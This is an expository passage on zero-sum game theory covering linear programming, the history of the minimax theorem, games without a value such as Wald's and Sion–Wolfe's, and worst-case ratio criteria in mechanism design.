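Setting two lines equal works for a table with two rows and two columns. Larger tables need a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The decision maker's program has one unknown probability for each option and one further unknown, *v*, for the guarantee:

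$$\text{maximize } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p_a\,u(a,s) \ge v \ \text{ for every state } s, \qquad \sum_a p_a = 1, \qquad p_a \ge 0.$$

Each state contributes one constraint, and nature's mixtures contribute none, because nature moves second here and gains nothing by mixing. Nature's program minimizes a number *w* subject to no option having an average payoff above *w*. The two programs are duals, so each constraint in one corresponds to an unknown in the other. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, their best values are equal if both have feasible solutions. Any probability distribution gives a feasible solution here, so duality gives another proof of the minimax theorem.

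If the value of the game is positive, a change of units shortens the calculation. Divide each probability by *v* and call the result *y*. The *y*s add up to 1/*v*, so making *v* large means making their sum small. For Table B, the program becomes

$$\text{minimize } y_1 + y_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 3y_1 + y_2 \ge 1, \quad 2y_2 \ge 1, \quad y_1, y_2 \ge 0.$$

The second constraint requires *y*₂ to be at least ½, and with *y*₂ = ½, the smallest *y*₁ that meets the first is 1/6. The sum is 2/3, so the value is 3/2. Multiplying the *y*s by 3/2 gives the probabilities ¼ and ¾. If a game's value might be zero or negative, adding a large enough constant to every entry makes it positive. This raises the value by that constant and leaves the optimal mixtures unchanged.

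George Dantzig, who developed linear programming in the 1940s, adapted its main algorithm, the simplex method, to games. His *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* (1956) works through a table whose rows are (4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 6), (6, 0, 4, 2, 6, 2) and (0, 7, 3, 6, 2, 2). In pure strategies, the maxmin is 2 and the minmax is 4. The method starts with nature playing the first column for certain, which could give the decision maker as much as 6. The first step adds the second column, with weights of 3/5 and 2/5, and nature's worst case falls to 3.6. The next step adds the fifth column, with weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the worst case falls to 10/3. No further column helps, so the method stops. The final calculation also gives the decision maker's mixture, one third on each row. Every column adds up to 10, so this mixture guarantees an average of 10/3 whichever column nature plays.

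An optimal mixture can use few options even when many are available. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949) show in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off* that if nature has *m* states, the decision maker has an optimal mixture of at most *m* options. The cook faces two states and so needs only two of the three options.

A game can also be solved by fictitious play, a kind of learning in which each side repeatedly plays its best reply to the mixture of the other side's past choices. The frequencies of their choices approach optimal play in every finite zero-sum game, but sometimes very slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, using a table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. With *n*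 rows and an unlucky way of breaking ties, the error can shrink as slowly as one over the *n*th root of the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the error in a table with ten rows takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many at the conjectured rate.

Deriving linear programming duality from the minimax theorem is harder than deriving the minimax theorem from duality. When Dantzig described his ideas to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann lectured him on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Dantzig then showed how to turn any linear program into a game. An optimal mixed strategy for that game solves the program if it gives positive probability to one particular strategy, but it may be uninformative if that probability is zero. Von Stengel argues that the extra assumption Dantzig used to exclude this case is enough by itself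 to prove duality, and gives a corrected derivation.

### When only one side has to mix

Each side's mixing closed half of the gap in Table B. In other tables the shares can be unequal, and sometimes one side's mixing closes the whole gap.

Take the earlier game with payoff (*x* − *y*)², where the decision maker picks *x* and nature picks *y*, both from 0 to 1. Its pure maxmin value was 0 and its pure minmax value was ¼. Now let the decision maker choose 0 or 1 with equal chance. For any *y*, the expected payoff is

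$$\tfrac12\,y^2 + \tfrac12\,(1-y)^2 \;=\; \tfrac14 + \left(y - \tfrac12\right)^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14.$$

The decision maker can therefore guarantee ¼. Nature can hold them to ¼ by playing ½ for certain, so the value is ¼. The maxmin value has risen to the minmax value, which is unchanged.

Nature has no reason to randomize because the payoff is convex in *y*. If nature draws *y* at random, the expected squared distance from any *x* is the squared distance from the average of *y*, plus the variance of *y*. The variance raises the decision maker's expected payoff, and nature can avoid it by always playing the average. Bohnenblust and colleagues prove a general version. If nature's choices form a compact convex set of dimension *n* and the payoff is continuous and convex in nature's choice, nature has an optimal pure strategy. If the decision maker's set is also compact and the payoff is continuous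 in their choice, they have an optimal mixture of at most *n* + 1 options. Here *n* is 1, so two options are enough.

Randomization by nature alone can also close the gap. In the earlier example with payoff *s*⁴/4 − *s*²/2 + *xs*, the pure maxmin value was −¼ and the pure minmax value was 0. If nature picks *s* = −1 or *s* = 1 with equal chance, the term *xs* averages to zero and the expected payoff is −¼ whatever *x* is. The decision maker can guarantee −¼ by playing *x* = 0, so that is the value of the game. The decision maker gains nothing by randomizing, even though the pure gap is ¼. A positive gap between the pure values therefore does not by itself show that a cautious decision maker should randomize. The gain from randomizing is the value of the game minus the pure maxmin value, which can be anything from zero to the whole gap.

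### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers zero-sum games with finite lists of options and states. It also makes two assumptions about randomizing itself.

The first is that the decision maker judges a mixture by its expected payoff. The best mixture in Table B has an expected payoff of 1.5, but its actual payoff is 3 or 1 under Left and 0 or 2 under Right. A decision maker who cared about the worst payoff that could occur would score the mixture at 0 and prefer Bottom, which always gives at least 1. The size of the entries also matters, which is why they must be utilities. Raising the 3 in Table B to 9 leaves the pure values at 1 and 2, but it lowers the best probability of Top from 1/4 to 1/10 and raises the mixed value from 1.5 to 1.8.

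The second assumption is that nature may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Knowing the probabilities does not help nature, since the maxmin value already allows it to reply to them. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, centre their description of the theorem on this point: each player can secure the value in expectation even if the other knows their strategy. Dantzig likewise explains mixing as protection for a player who fears being "found out". An opponent who has worked out the mixture still cannot know which option will be drawn, as they could if the player always chose the same one.

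The protection disappears if nature can see the draw before it replies. In Table B, nature would answer Top with Right and Bottom with Left, so playing Top with probability ¼ and Bottom with probability ¾ would earn ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75 on average, less than Bottom alone guarantees. The same problem arises if the state depends on the draw in some other way. The theorem assumes that the two sides' draws are independent, which is why the expected payoff formula multiplies *p* by *q*.

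### From 1928 to 1944

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced mixed strategies before von Neumann. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes a series of notes on games that Borel published between 1921 and 1927. Borel studied games that treat both players alike and asked whether a player could always find a mixture that protects them from losing on average. He found such mixtures for games with three and then five pure strategies. He expected the answer to be no for larger games, but by 1926 had left the question open. Kjeldsen thinks Borel differed from von Neumann mainly in not considering both players' mixtures at the same time, so he didn't compare a maxmin with a minmax.

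Von Neumann presented the minimax theorem in Göttingen in December 1926 and published the proof in 1928. He reportedly heard of Borel's notes only while correcting the printer's proofs, and Kjeldsen finds this credible. According to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*, Borel himself communicated von Neumann's first announcement to the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

Von Neumann's 1928 proof covered expected payoffs and, more generally, any continuous payoff that is quasiconcave in one side's probabilities and quasiconvex in the other's, although he didn't yet use those names. He removed the probabilities one at a time until each side was choosing a single number from an interval. He then looked for a number *x* that is a best reply to some *y* which is itself a best reply to *x*. In modern terms, this is a search for a fixed point, a point that a mapping sends to itself, and some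 historians have described the proof that way. Kjeldsen points out that the paper never mentions fixed points and doesn't set up a system of linear inequalities to solve.

Those connections came later. In the early 1930s von Neumann worked on a model of an economy that grows at a steady rate, which he published in 1937. The model leads to a system of inequalities, which he solved by finding a saddle point of the ratio of total income to total cost. To prove that the saddle point exists, he extended Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a basic result in topology. In a footnote, he called the problem "oddly connected" with the earlier one about games. Kjeldsen takes "oddly" as evidence that von Neumann hadn't seen the connection in 1928.

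In 1938 the French mathematician Jean Ville gave the first algebraic proof of the minimax theorem, in a volume of Borel's treatise on probability. Oskar Morgenstern found it by chance in a library while writing *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* with von Neumann. Their book, published in 1944, has a new, similar proof based on the geometry of convex sets. It first shows that, for every table, either the decision maker has a mixture with an expected payoff of at least 0 in every state, or nature has a mixture that holds every option to 0 or less. So 0 can never lie strictly between the maxmin and minmax values. Subtracting any number from every entry in the table lowers both values by that number, so that number can't lie strictly between the original values either. The two values are therefore equal.

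In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the true founder of game theory, and that von Neumann had "simply entered an open door" in proving the minimax theorem, because equivalent results about linear inequalities already existed. Von Neumann replied that there could be no theory of games of this kind without the theorem, and that the link with convex sets had been far from obvious between 1921 and 1938. Kjeldsen's evidence supports him on the second point, since he needed years to see the link himself. *On equivalent results in minimax theory* (2004) in turn uses the finite theorem of 1928 to derive later minimax theorems by Wald, Ville, Kakutani and others, several of which cover infinite sets of strategies.

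## Games with infinitely many options, where a gap can survive mixing

Von Neumann's theorem covers tables with finitely many options and states. When there are infinitely many of both, randomizing may close only part of the gap, or none of it.

### The larger-number game

The decision maker and nature each pick a positive whole number, and the larger number wins. The decision maker gets 1 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss. Wald described a game of this kind in 1945. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, gives a short proof that the maxmin value is 0 and the minmax value is 1, even when both sides may randomize.

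If the decision maker moves first, they might toss a coin until it lands heads and pick the number of tosses. If nature replies with 11, the decision maker wins only if the first ten tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1/1,024. In any mixture, the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to 1, so the probability of drawing *n* or more shrinks toward 0 as *n* grows. Nature can therefore make the decision maker's chance of winning as small as it wants by choosing a large enough number, and the maxmin value is 0. If nature moves first, the same reasoning applies to its mixture, and the minmax value is 1. The pure values are also 0 and 1, so mixing does not narrow the gap.

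Capping the numbers at 100 would remove the gap, because the maximizer could choose 100 and never lose, making the value 1. If ties counted as losses for the maximizer, the value would be 0. The tie rule determines the value of every capped version but has no effect on the uncapped game, where the player who moves second can always win without a tie.

A gap of this kind can occur only when both sides have infinitely many choices. Wald also showed that the two values are equal if one side has a finite list of choices and the other a countably infinite one. For games in which every payoff is 0 or 1, Holzman proves that the two values are equal in a game and in every smaller game made by deleting options and states exactly when none of these games is a copy of the larger-number game.

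### Sion and Wolfe's game on the unit square

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game with a gap in which neither side can run off to infinity. The decision maker picks *x* and nature picks *y*, both from 0 to 1, and the payoff is

$$K(x,y) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } x < y < x+\tfrac12,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } y = x \text{ or } y = x+\tfrac12,\\ \;\;\,1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

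The rule describes a contest in which the decision maker and nature each divide one unit of force between two battlefields. The decision maker sends *x* to the first, nature sends *y*, and each sends the rest to the second, where nature already has an extra half unit. The larger force wins each battlefield. The decision maker wins the first if *x* > *y* and the second if *y* > *x* + ½, so the decision maker can never win both. The payoff is 1 if the decision maker wins one, −1 if they lose both, and 0 if they tie one and lose the other.

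The payoff jumps along the lines *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* + ½. At *x* = 0.40, the decision maker gets 1 if *y* is 0.39, 0 if it is 0.40 and −1 if it is 0.41. When both numbers are below ½, the larger one wins, so the game contains a copy of the larger-number game, with ½ in the place of infinity. Each side wants to be just below ½ and nearer to it than the other. Choosing ½ itself can be worse for either side. Against *y* = 1, the decision maker gets 1 with a number just below ½ but 0 with ½. Against *x* = 0, a number just below ½ holds the decision maker to −1, while ½ gives them 0.

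With pure strategies, the maxmin value is 0 and the minmax value is 1. With mixing, they are 1/3 and 3/7, as *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) reports from the original paper. Mixing therefore reduces the gap from 1 to 2/21, or about 0.095.

### Why the values are 1/3 and 3/7

The decision maker can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/3 by picking 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If nature picks a number strictly between 0 and ½, the expected payoff is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3. If nature picks 1, the expected payoff is 1/3 + 0 = 1/3. Every other choice by nature gives at least 2/3.

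No mixture guarantees more. Let *a* be the probability that the decision maker picks a number below ½. If *a* is at most 1/3, nature can reply with 1. Only numbers below ½ earn a positive payoff against 1, so the expected payoff is at most *a*. If *a* is more than 1/3, nature can reply with a number below ½ but so close to it that the decision maker has almost no chance of picking a number between the two. The payoff is then −1 with probability about *a* and otherwise 1, which averages about 1 − 2*a*, less than 1/3.

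When nature moves first, it can hold the decision maker to an expected payoff of 3/7 by picking ¼ with probability 1/7, ½ with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7. Against this mixture, the decision maker gets 3/7 on average by choosing 0, 1 or any number strictly between ¼ and ½, and less by choosing any other number. Choosing 1, for example, wins against ¼ and ½ and ties against 1, which gives 1/7 + 2/7 = 3/7.

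Nature cannot push the minmax value any lower, because the best of three replies always earns at least about 3/7. The table shows what each reply earns, depending on where nature's number falls.

| Reply | Weight | *y* = 0 | 0 < *y* < ½ | *y* = ½ | ½ < *y* < 1 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/7 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Just below ½ | 1/7 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
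| Weighted average | | 5/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

The middle row is accurate except when nature's number falls in a short interval just below ½ or just below 1. A decision maker who knows nature's mixture can choose a number close enough to ½ to make the probability of those intervals negligible. The weighted average is at least 3/7 in every column, so against any mixture nature uses, at least one of the three replies earns at least 3/7, or very nearly that.

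A decision maker who moves first cannot guarantee 3/7 with the same weights. They would have to name a specific number just below ½, such as 0.499, and nature could reply with 0.4995, making the expected payoff −2/7 − 1/7 + 4/7 = 1/7.

### Glicksberg's theorem

Irving Glicksberg's theorem gives conditions that rule out such gaps. If both sets of pure strategies are compact, and the payoff is upper semicontinuous or lower semicontinuous jointly in the two choices, the maxmin and minmax values in mixed strategies are equal. Glicksberg proved this for compact metric spaces, which include all compact sets in ordinary space, in a 1950 RAND memorandum, *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs*. Some accounts credit the theorem to Glicksberg (1952), *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, but that paper treats continuous payoffs, for which both sides also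 have optimal mixtures. Under semicontinuity alone, one side may have no optimal mixture and only be able to come close to the value. For example, if the payoff is *y* when *y* is above 0 but 1 when *y* = 0, nature can bring the payoff as near to 0 as it likes but can't make it 0.

Mertens (1983), in *The Minmax Theorem for U.S.C.-L.S.C. Payoff Functions*, proves a minmax theorem for compact sets that keeps Sion's semicontinuity conditions and requires the payoff to be bounded above or below. Because players can mix, the theorem does not need Sion's conditions on shape.

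One step of Mertens's proof shows what the conditions do. Let *w* be the minmax value. If nature may use only a finite list of states, the restriction cannot help nature, so the decision maker has a mixture that earns at least *w* in every listed state. A longer list may require a different mixture. If the options are compact, these mixtures approach a limit as the list grows. If the payoff is also upper semicontinuous in the option, the limit earns at least *w* in every state, so the decision maker can guarantee *w*.

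In the larger-number game, compactness fails. The decision maker can win by picking 100 if nature is limited to numbers up to 100, and by picking 1,000 if the limit is 1,000. These winning choices grow without bound, so they don't approach any whole number.

In the Sion–Wolfe game, both sets are compact, but the payoff is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous, because it is 0 on the line *y* = *x*, 1 on one side and −1 on the other. The weights in the table guarantee 3/7 against any finite list of states if the decision maker's middle number is close enough to ½. In the limit, that number becomes ½, which earns 0 instead of 1 against *y* = 1, and the guarantee falls to 2/7.

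Changing the payoff at ties can make the payoff function semicontinuous, but the value of the game then depends on the payoff chosen. If every tie pays 1, the function is upper semicontinuous, and the decision maker can guarantee a payoff of 1 by picking option 1. If every tie pays −1, it is lower semicontinuous and the value is 0. The decision maker guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0 by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nature keeps it to at most 0 by picking ½ or 1 with equal probability.

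A much smaller change is enough to create a value. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, lower the payoff from 1 to 0 at the point *x* = 1, *y* = 0. Both sides then play optimally by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and the value is 1/3. The payoff is still not semicontinuous, so Glicksberg's conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary for a value to exist.

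### Parthasarathy's theorem

T. Parthasarathy's theorem of 1970 allows jumps in the payoff that Glicksberg's does not, but it restricts one side's mixtures. One side chooses a number *x* and the other a number *y*, both from 0 to 1. The payoff must be bounded and continuous except on finitely many curves, each of which gives *y* as a continuous function of *x*. One side may use only absolutely continuous distributions, which have a density and so give each number probability zero. Under these conditions, the two values are equal.

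The Sion–Wolfe payoff meets the conditions on the jumps, which lie on two straight lines. The original game violates the restriction on mixtures, because both sides may put positive probability on single numbers such as ½ and 1. Imposing the restriction gives the game a value, but that value depends on which side is restricted.

- If it binds nature, the decision maker can pick 1 and win with certainty, because nature has no chance of picking exactly 1. The value is 1.
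- If it binds the decision maker, nature can toss a fair coin between ½ and 1. Every *x* other than 0, ½ and 1 wins against one of these and loses to the other, so the expected payoff is 0. The decision maker can guarantee 0 by drawing, with equal chance, from a very short interval at either end. The value is 0.

The larger-number game would still have a gap if the players could use smooth distributions over all positive numbers. The probability of drawing a very large number would still shrink toward 0, so the player who moved second could choose a number larger than almost all of the other's distribution. The game doesn't meet the condition that the options lie in a bounded interval.

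In other games, a ban on smooth distributions can create a gap. Mertens describes an example by Harold Kuhn in which the decision maker picks a number from 0 to 1, nature picks a continuous function on that interval with values from 0 to 1 and an average of ½, and the payoff is the function's value at the number. The decision maker guarantees an average payoff of ½ by drawing uniformly from the interval. If the decision maker may mix only finitely many numbers, nature can choose a function that is zero at all of them, and the guarantee drops to 0. The payoff is continuous, but nature's set of functions is not compact. Mertens therefore prefers theorems in which finite mixtures come arbitrarily close to the value, since players can always carry out such mixtures.

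### Finite grids and "just below ½"

Real choices come in finite steps, and a game on any finite grid has a value, by von Neumann's theorem. But Aspect and Ewerhart find that the values for the Sion–Wolfe game depend on details that should not matter. Dividing the interval into an even number of equal steps, four or more, gives a value of 2/5, however fine the grid. An odd number, five or more, gives 3/7. In the odd case, the line *y* = *x* + ½ misses every grid point, and three ways of adjusting the payoff to restore the ties give 1/3, 2/5 and ½. The last exceeds the minmax value of the original game.

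The result depends on which player can get closer to ½. Aspect and Ewerhart also restrict only one player to an even grid. The value is 1/3 if the decision maker is on the grid and 3/7 if nature is, matching the maxmin and minmax values of the original game. The game also has a value if nature's head start is slightly more than half a unit (1/3) or slightly less (½). Between one third and one unit, only a head start of exactly half a unit leaves a gap.

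Another remedy is to let the players choose "just below ½" as a strategy. No ordinary probability distribution can represent this choice, because the probability it gives to the interval between ½ − *ε* and ½ must shrink to 0 with *ε*. Finitely additive probabilities need not meet that requirement, because they add up over any finite number of separate events but not necessarily over infinitely many. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) prove in *All Games Have Equilibria* that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in such strategies. In the Sion–Wolfe game, they find equilibria worth 2/5 if both sides can get equally close to ½ and 1/3 if nature can get closer.

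The larger-number game shows the same dependence. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) reports an earlier finding that finitely additive strategies give the game a value, but that the value depends on the order in which the two sides' probabilities are averaged. Khan and colleagues conclude that a game on a continuum is not fully specified until we know which large finite sets it represents. They accept that a zero-sum game can then have more than one value. For a cautious decision maker, an assumption about who can get closer to ½ therefore has the same effect as an assumption about who moves first.

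### What a missing value means for a worst-case decision

Wald's rule still gives an answer in the Sion–Wolfe game. A decision maker who commits to a mixture and judges it by the worst state can guarantee 1/3 and no more. One who learns nature's mixture before choosing can guarantee 3/7, or as close to it as they like. In a finite table the two guarantees would be equal, but here the term "worst-case optimum" is ambiguous unless the order of moves is specified.

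The distinction also matters when one uses the best reply to the least favourable distribution to find the guarantee. In the Sion–Wolfe game, this method gives 3/7, which is a correct upper bound on the guarantee, but no mixture attains it. In the larger-number game, the bound is 1 and the true guarantee is 0. Every mixture has that same guarantee, so picking 1 is as good as picking a million under Wald's rule.

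If the two sides choose at the same time, neither moves first, and the cycle from Table B returns among the mixtures. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a result by Stef Tijs that a zero-sum game has a value exactly when, for every positive tolerance, some pair of mixtures leaves neither side able to gain more than that tolerance by switching. The Sion–Wolfe gap is 2/21, so for any pair of mixtures, at least one side can gain 1/21, or as near to it as they like, by switching.

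## Worst-case ratios: why nature must also randomize

Wald's rule treats a payoff of 2 the same whether the best possible payoff was 2 or 6. A worst-case ratio accounts for the difference by dividing each payoff by the best payoff possible in the same state. This removes nearly every pure saddle point, including the one in Table A.

### Payoffs as shares of the best

The benchmark in state *s* is the best possible payoff there, *h*(*s*) = max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*). An option's ratio in that state is *u*(*a*, *s*)/*h*(*s*), and its worst-case ratio is its smallest ratio over all states. The maxmin ratio is the largest worst-case ratio that any choice obtains. Payoffs must not be negative, so every ratio lies between 0 and 1. If the benchmark in a state is 0, every option earns the best possible payoff, and Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, counts the ratio there as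 1.

In Table A, option *a* pays 2 in both states and option *b* pays 1 in state 1 and 6 in state 2. The benchmarks are therefore 2 and 6, and the ratios are:

| Ratios for Table A | State 1 | State 2 | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| *b* | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Column maximum | 1 | 1 | |

The cautious choice changes from *a* to *b*. The original table had a saddle point at option *a* and state 1, but nature would now switch to state 2, where *a* obtains only a third of the benchmark. The pure maxmin value is 1/2 and the pure minmax value is 1, so the gap is 1/2.

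The minmax value is 1 in every such table. If the decision maker knows which state nature has chosen, they can pick the best option for that state and obtain the whole benchmark, so every column contains a 1. A pure saddle point can therefore exist only if some row consists entirely of 1s, which means that one option is best in every state.

Proving that a ratio guarantee below 1 is the best possible therefore requires a mixture of states. In the original Table A, by contrast, state 1 alone was enough to prove that 2 was the best possible guarantee.

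### The mixed solution

Suppose the decision maker plays *a* with probability *p*. The expected ratio is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 in state 1 and *p*/3 + (1 − *p*) in state 2. Both equal 5/7 at *p* = 3/7. If nature plays state 1 with probability *q*, the expected ratio is *q* + (1 − *q*)/3 for option *a* and *q*/2 + (1 − *q*) for option *b*. Both equal 5/7 at *q* = 4/7. So the value is 5/7, or about 0.71.

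If the decision maker could randomize but nature could not, the maxmin value would rise from 1/2 to 5/7 while the minmax value would stay at 1. Letting nature randomize too closes the remaining gap of 2/7.

The mixture has expected payoffs of 10/7 in state 1 and 30/7 in state 2. Its worst expected payoff, 10/7, is below the 2 that *a* guarantees, so raising the guaranteed share of the benchmark can lower the guaranteed expected payoff. The same happens in Table B, whose ratios are (1, 0) for Top and (1/3, 1) for Bottom. The mixture with the highest guaranteed ratio plays Top with probability 2/5 and guarantees 3/5 of the benchmark. Its worst expected payoff is 1.2, compared with 1.5 for the mixture that plays Top with probability 1/4.

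### Scale and the position of zero

Hartline traces the use of ratios in auction theory to computer scientists, who brought it over from the study of approximation algorithms around 2000. Ratios suited them because ratios don't depend on scale. If every payoff in state 2 of Table A were ten times larger, the table of ratios would be the same. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the benchmark, does depend on scale, and the regret of *a* in state 2 would rise from 4 to 40.

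Hartline argues that the ratio is the right criterion when the scale of the problem is unknown and unlimited. As the stakes shrink toward zero, the guaranteed payoff goes to zero under any method, and as they grow, the worst regret becomes unbounded. Only the ratio still distinguishes good methods from bad ones. Hartline adds that marketplaces and estate agents charge a percentage of the sale price, so sellers already compare their services by the share lost. Hartline accepts that guaranteed payoffs and regret are useful when the scale has limits.

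The standard objection from economists is that a ratio depends on where zero lies. If a fixed fee subtracts 1 from every entry of Table A, the payoffs become (1, 1) for *a* and (0, 5) for *b*, and the ratios become (1, 1/5) and (0, 1). Wald's rule still chooses *a*, but the pure choice by worst-case ratio moves from *b* to *a*. Hartline replies that zero has a natural meaning in auctions and trade: no sale and no revenue. That reply works for money earned but not for the cook's omelet, because a utility scale fitted to preferences among gambles has no natural zero, and the share of the best utility means little until someone chooses a zero.

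### Expected ratios and ratios of expectations

Nature's mixture can enter the score in two ways. The value of 5/7 came from the expected ratio, which divides in each state and then averages:

$$\sum_s q_s\,\frac{u(a,s)}{h(s)}.$$

The ratio of expectations averages first and then divides:

$$\frac{\sum_s w_s\,u(a,s)}{\sum_s w_s\,h(s)}.$$

The expected ratio and the ratio of expectations can differ widely under the same weights. At (4/7, 3/7), the expected ratio is 5/7 for both options, but the ratio of expectations is 7/13 for *a* and 11/13 for *b*, because the large payoffs in state 2 dominate both sums.

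The two scores agree if the weights change as well. Divide each of nature's weights by the benchmark in that state and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$w_s = \frac{q_s/h(s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_t \frac{q_t}{h(t)}.$$

The expected payoff under *w* is the expected ratio under *q* divided by *Z*. The expected benchmark under *w* is the sum of the *q*s divided by *Z*, which is 1/*Z*. Dividing the first by the second cancels *Z* and leaves the expected ratio under *q*, for every option and every mixture of options. Multiplying each *w* by its benchmark and rescaling recovers *q*, so every *q* has exactly one partner *w*, which gives all options the same scores. Nature can therefore hold the decision maker to the same value whether the score is the expected ratio or the expected payoff divided by the expected benchmark.

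For Table A, dividing 4/7 by 2 and 3/7 by 6 gives 4/14 and 1/14, which rescale to the weights (4/5, 1/5). Under these weights, the expected payoff is 2 for *a* and 4/5 + 6/5 = 2 for *b*, while the expected benchmark is 8/5 + 6/5 = 14/5. The ratio of expected payoff to expected benchmark is therefore 2 ÷ (14/5) = 5/7 for both options.

The ratio of expectations is usually easier to work with. Once nature's distribution is fixed, the expected benchmark is a constant, so the best reply is the option with the highest expected payoff. In *Extension of Minimax for Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, Hartline and Johnsen (2023) prove by another route that this ratio gives valid bounds. A ratio of averages lies between the smallest and largest of the individual ratios, so nature, when it moves second, gains nothing from being allowed to reply with a distribution scored by the ratio of expectations. Letting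 nature move first then gives a bound in terms of that ratio. Their argument allows the benchmark to depend on the decision maker's choice. It also avoids a problem with reweighting when there are infinitely many states, where the sum *Z* can be infinite if the benchmarks come arbitrarily close to zero.

Reweighting also assumes that nature may use any distribution over the states. Suppose nature must draw two numbers independently, each 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the benchmark is the larger. Each of the four pairs has probability 1/4. Dividing these probabilities by the benchmarks and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 2/5 for (1, 1) and 1/5 for each of the others. The two numbers are no longer independent, because each is 1 with probability 3/5, so independence would give (1, 1) a probability of 9/25 instead of 10/25.

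This restriction is standard for prophet inequalities, which compare someone who must accept or reject random offers one at a time with a prophet who sees them all in advance. *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio* (2022) shows that, for a given family of rules on which offers can be accepted together, the best guarantees for the ratio of expectations and the expected ratio still agree up to a constant factor. For an individual problem, the ratio of expectations is at least 1/68 of the expected ratio, but there is no such guarantee in the other direction.

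### The inverted ratio

Many papers divide the benchmark by the payoff, so that 5/7 becomes 7/5 and smaller is better. Hartline calls this a matter of convention, which is true provided that one averages the payoff over the decision maker's coin before dividing. Averaging the inverted ratios instead produces a different game.

In Table A, the inverted ratios are 1 and 3 for *a*, and 2 and 1 for *b*. If the decision maker plays *a* with probability *p*, the average is 2 − *p* in state 1 and 1 + 2*p* in state 2. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, which gives a value of 5/3, not 7/5. The effect is larger in Table B, where Top yields 0 under Right. Its inverted ratio there is infinite, so any mixture that includes Top has an infinite average. Bottom alone is therefore the best choice by this measure, with an inverted ratio of 3, although playing Top two-fifths of the time guarantees 3/5 of the benchmark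 in expectation.

A subtler error is to average over the coin correctly but test nature's mixture only against single options. With nature's weights at (4/7, 3/7), the average inverted ratio is 13/7 for *a* and 11/7 for *b*, which seems to show that no choice can do better than 11/7. But the mixture that plays *a* with probability 3/7 obtains 7/5 in both states. The rule that the second mover gains nothing by randomizing depends on a score that is linear in the mixture, and the reciprocal of an expected payoff is not linear. The ratio of expectations avoids the error. With weights of (4/5, 1/5), the expected benchmark of 14/5 divided by the expected payoff of 2 is 7/5 for both options.

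Cost problems avoid the difficulty because their usual score, the competitive ratio, divides the cost by the best possible cost. The decision maker's mixture affects only the numerator, so the score is linear in the mixture.

### Best in hindsight, or best for a known distribution

The benchmark so far has been the best choice made in hindsight by someone who knows the state, but in many problems nobody could know it. An auctioneer cannot know what each bidder is willing to pay, though a well-informed one might know the distribution of those values. Hartline's main benchmark is therefore the expected payoff of the best auction for that distribution.

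For Table A, let *w* be the probability of state 1. The hindsight benchmark is 2*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − 4*w*, which is linear in *w*. The known-distribution benchmark is the larger of the two options' expected payoffs, 2 for *a* and 6 − 5*w* for *b*. It falls linearly until *w* = 4/5 and is flat after that. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and here the bend is at nature's best weights, *w* = 4/5, where the hindsight benchmark is 14/5 and the known-distribution benchmark is 2.

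Replacing the hindsight benchmark with the known-distribution one does not change the decision maker's guarantee if nature may choose any distribution. The known-distribution benchmark is never larger, so every choice scores at least as well as before. But the two benchmarks are equal when the state is certain, and nature can always make it certain. The mixture that plays *a* with probability 3/7 still scores 5/7 in the worst case. Hartline and Johnsen (2021) observe in *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* that the problem reduces to ordinary worst-case design when nature may choose any distribution.

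The minmax value becomes 1, because if nature commits to any single distribution, the decision maker replies with the best option for it. Sion's theorem does not rule out the gap between 5/7 and 1, because it requires the score to be quasiconvex in nature's choice, which means the score can never rise and then fall. Here it does, since the mixture that scores 5/7 at either certain state scores 1 at *w* = 4/5. A linear payoff divided by a convex benchmark is always quasiconcave.

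Nature can restore equality by drawing a distribution at random. The decision maker knows the odds of that draw but not its result. In Table A, nature draws "state 1 for certain" with probability 4/7 and "state 2 for certain" with probability 3/7, and the value is again 5/7.

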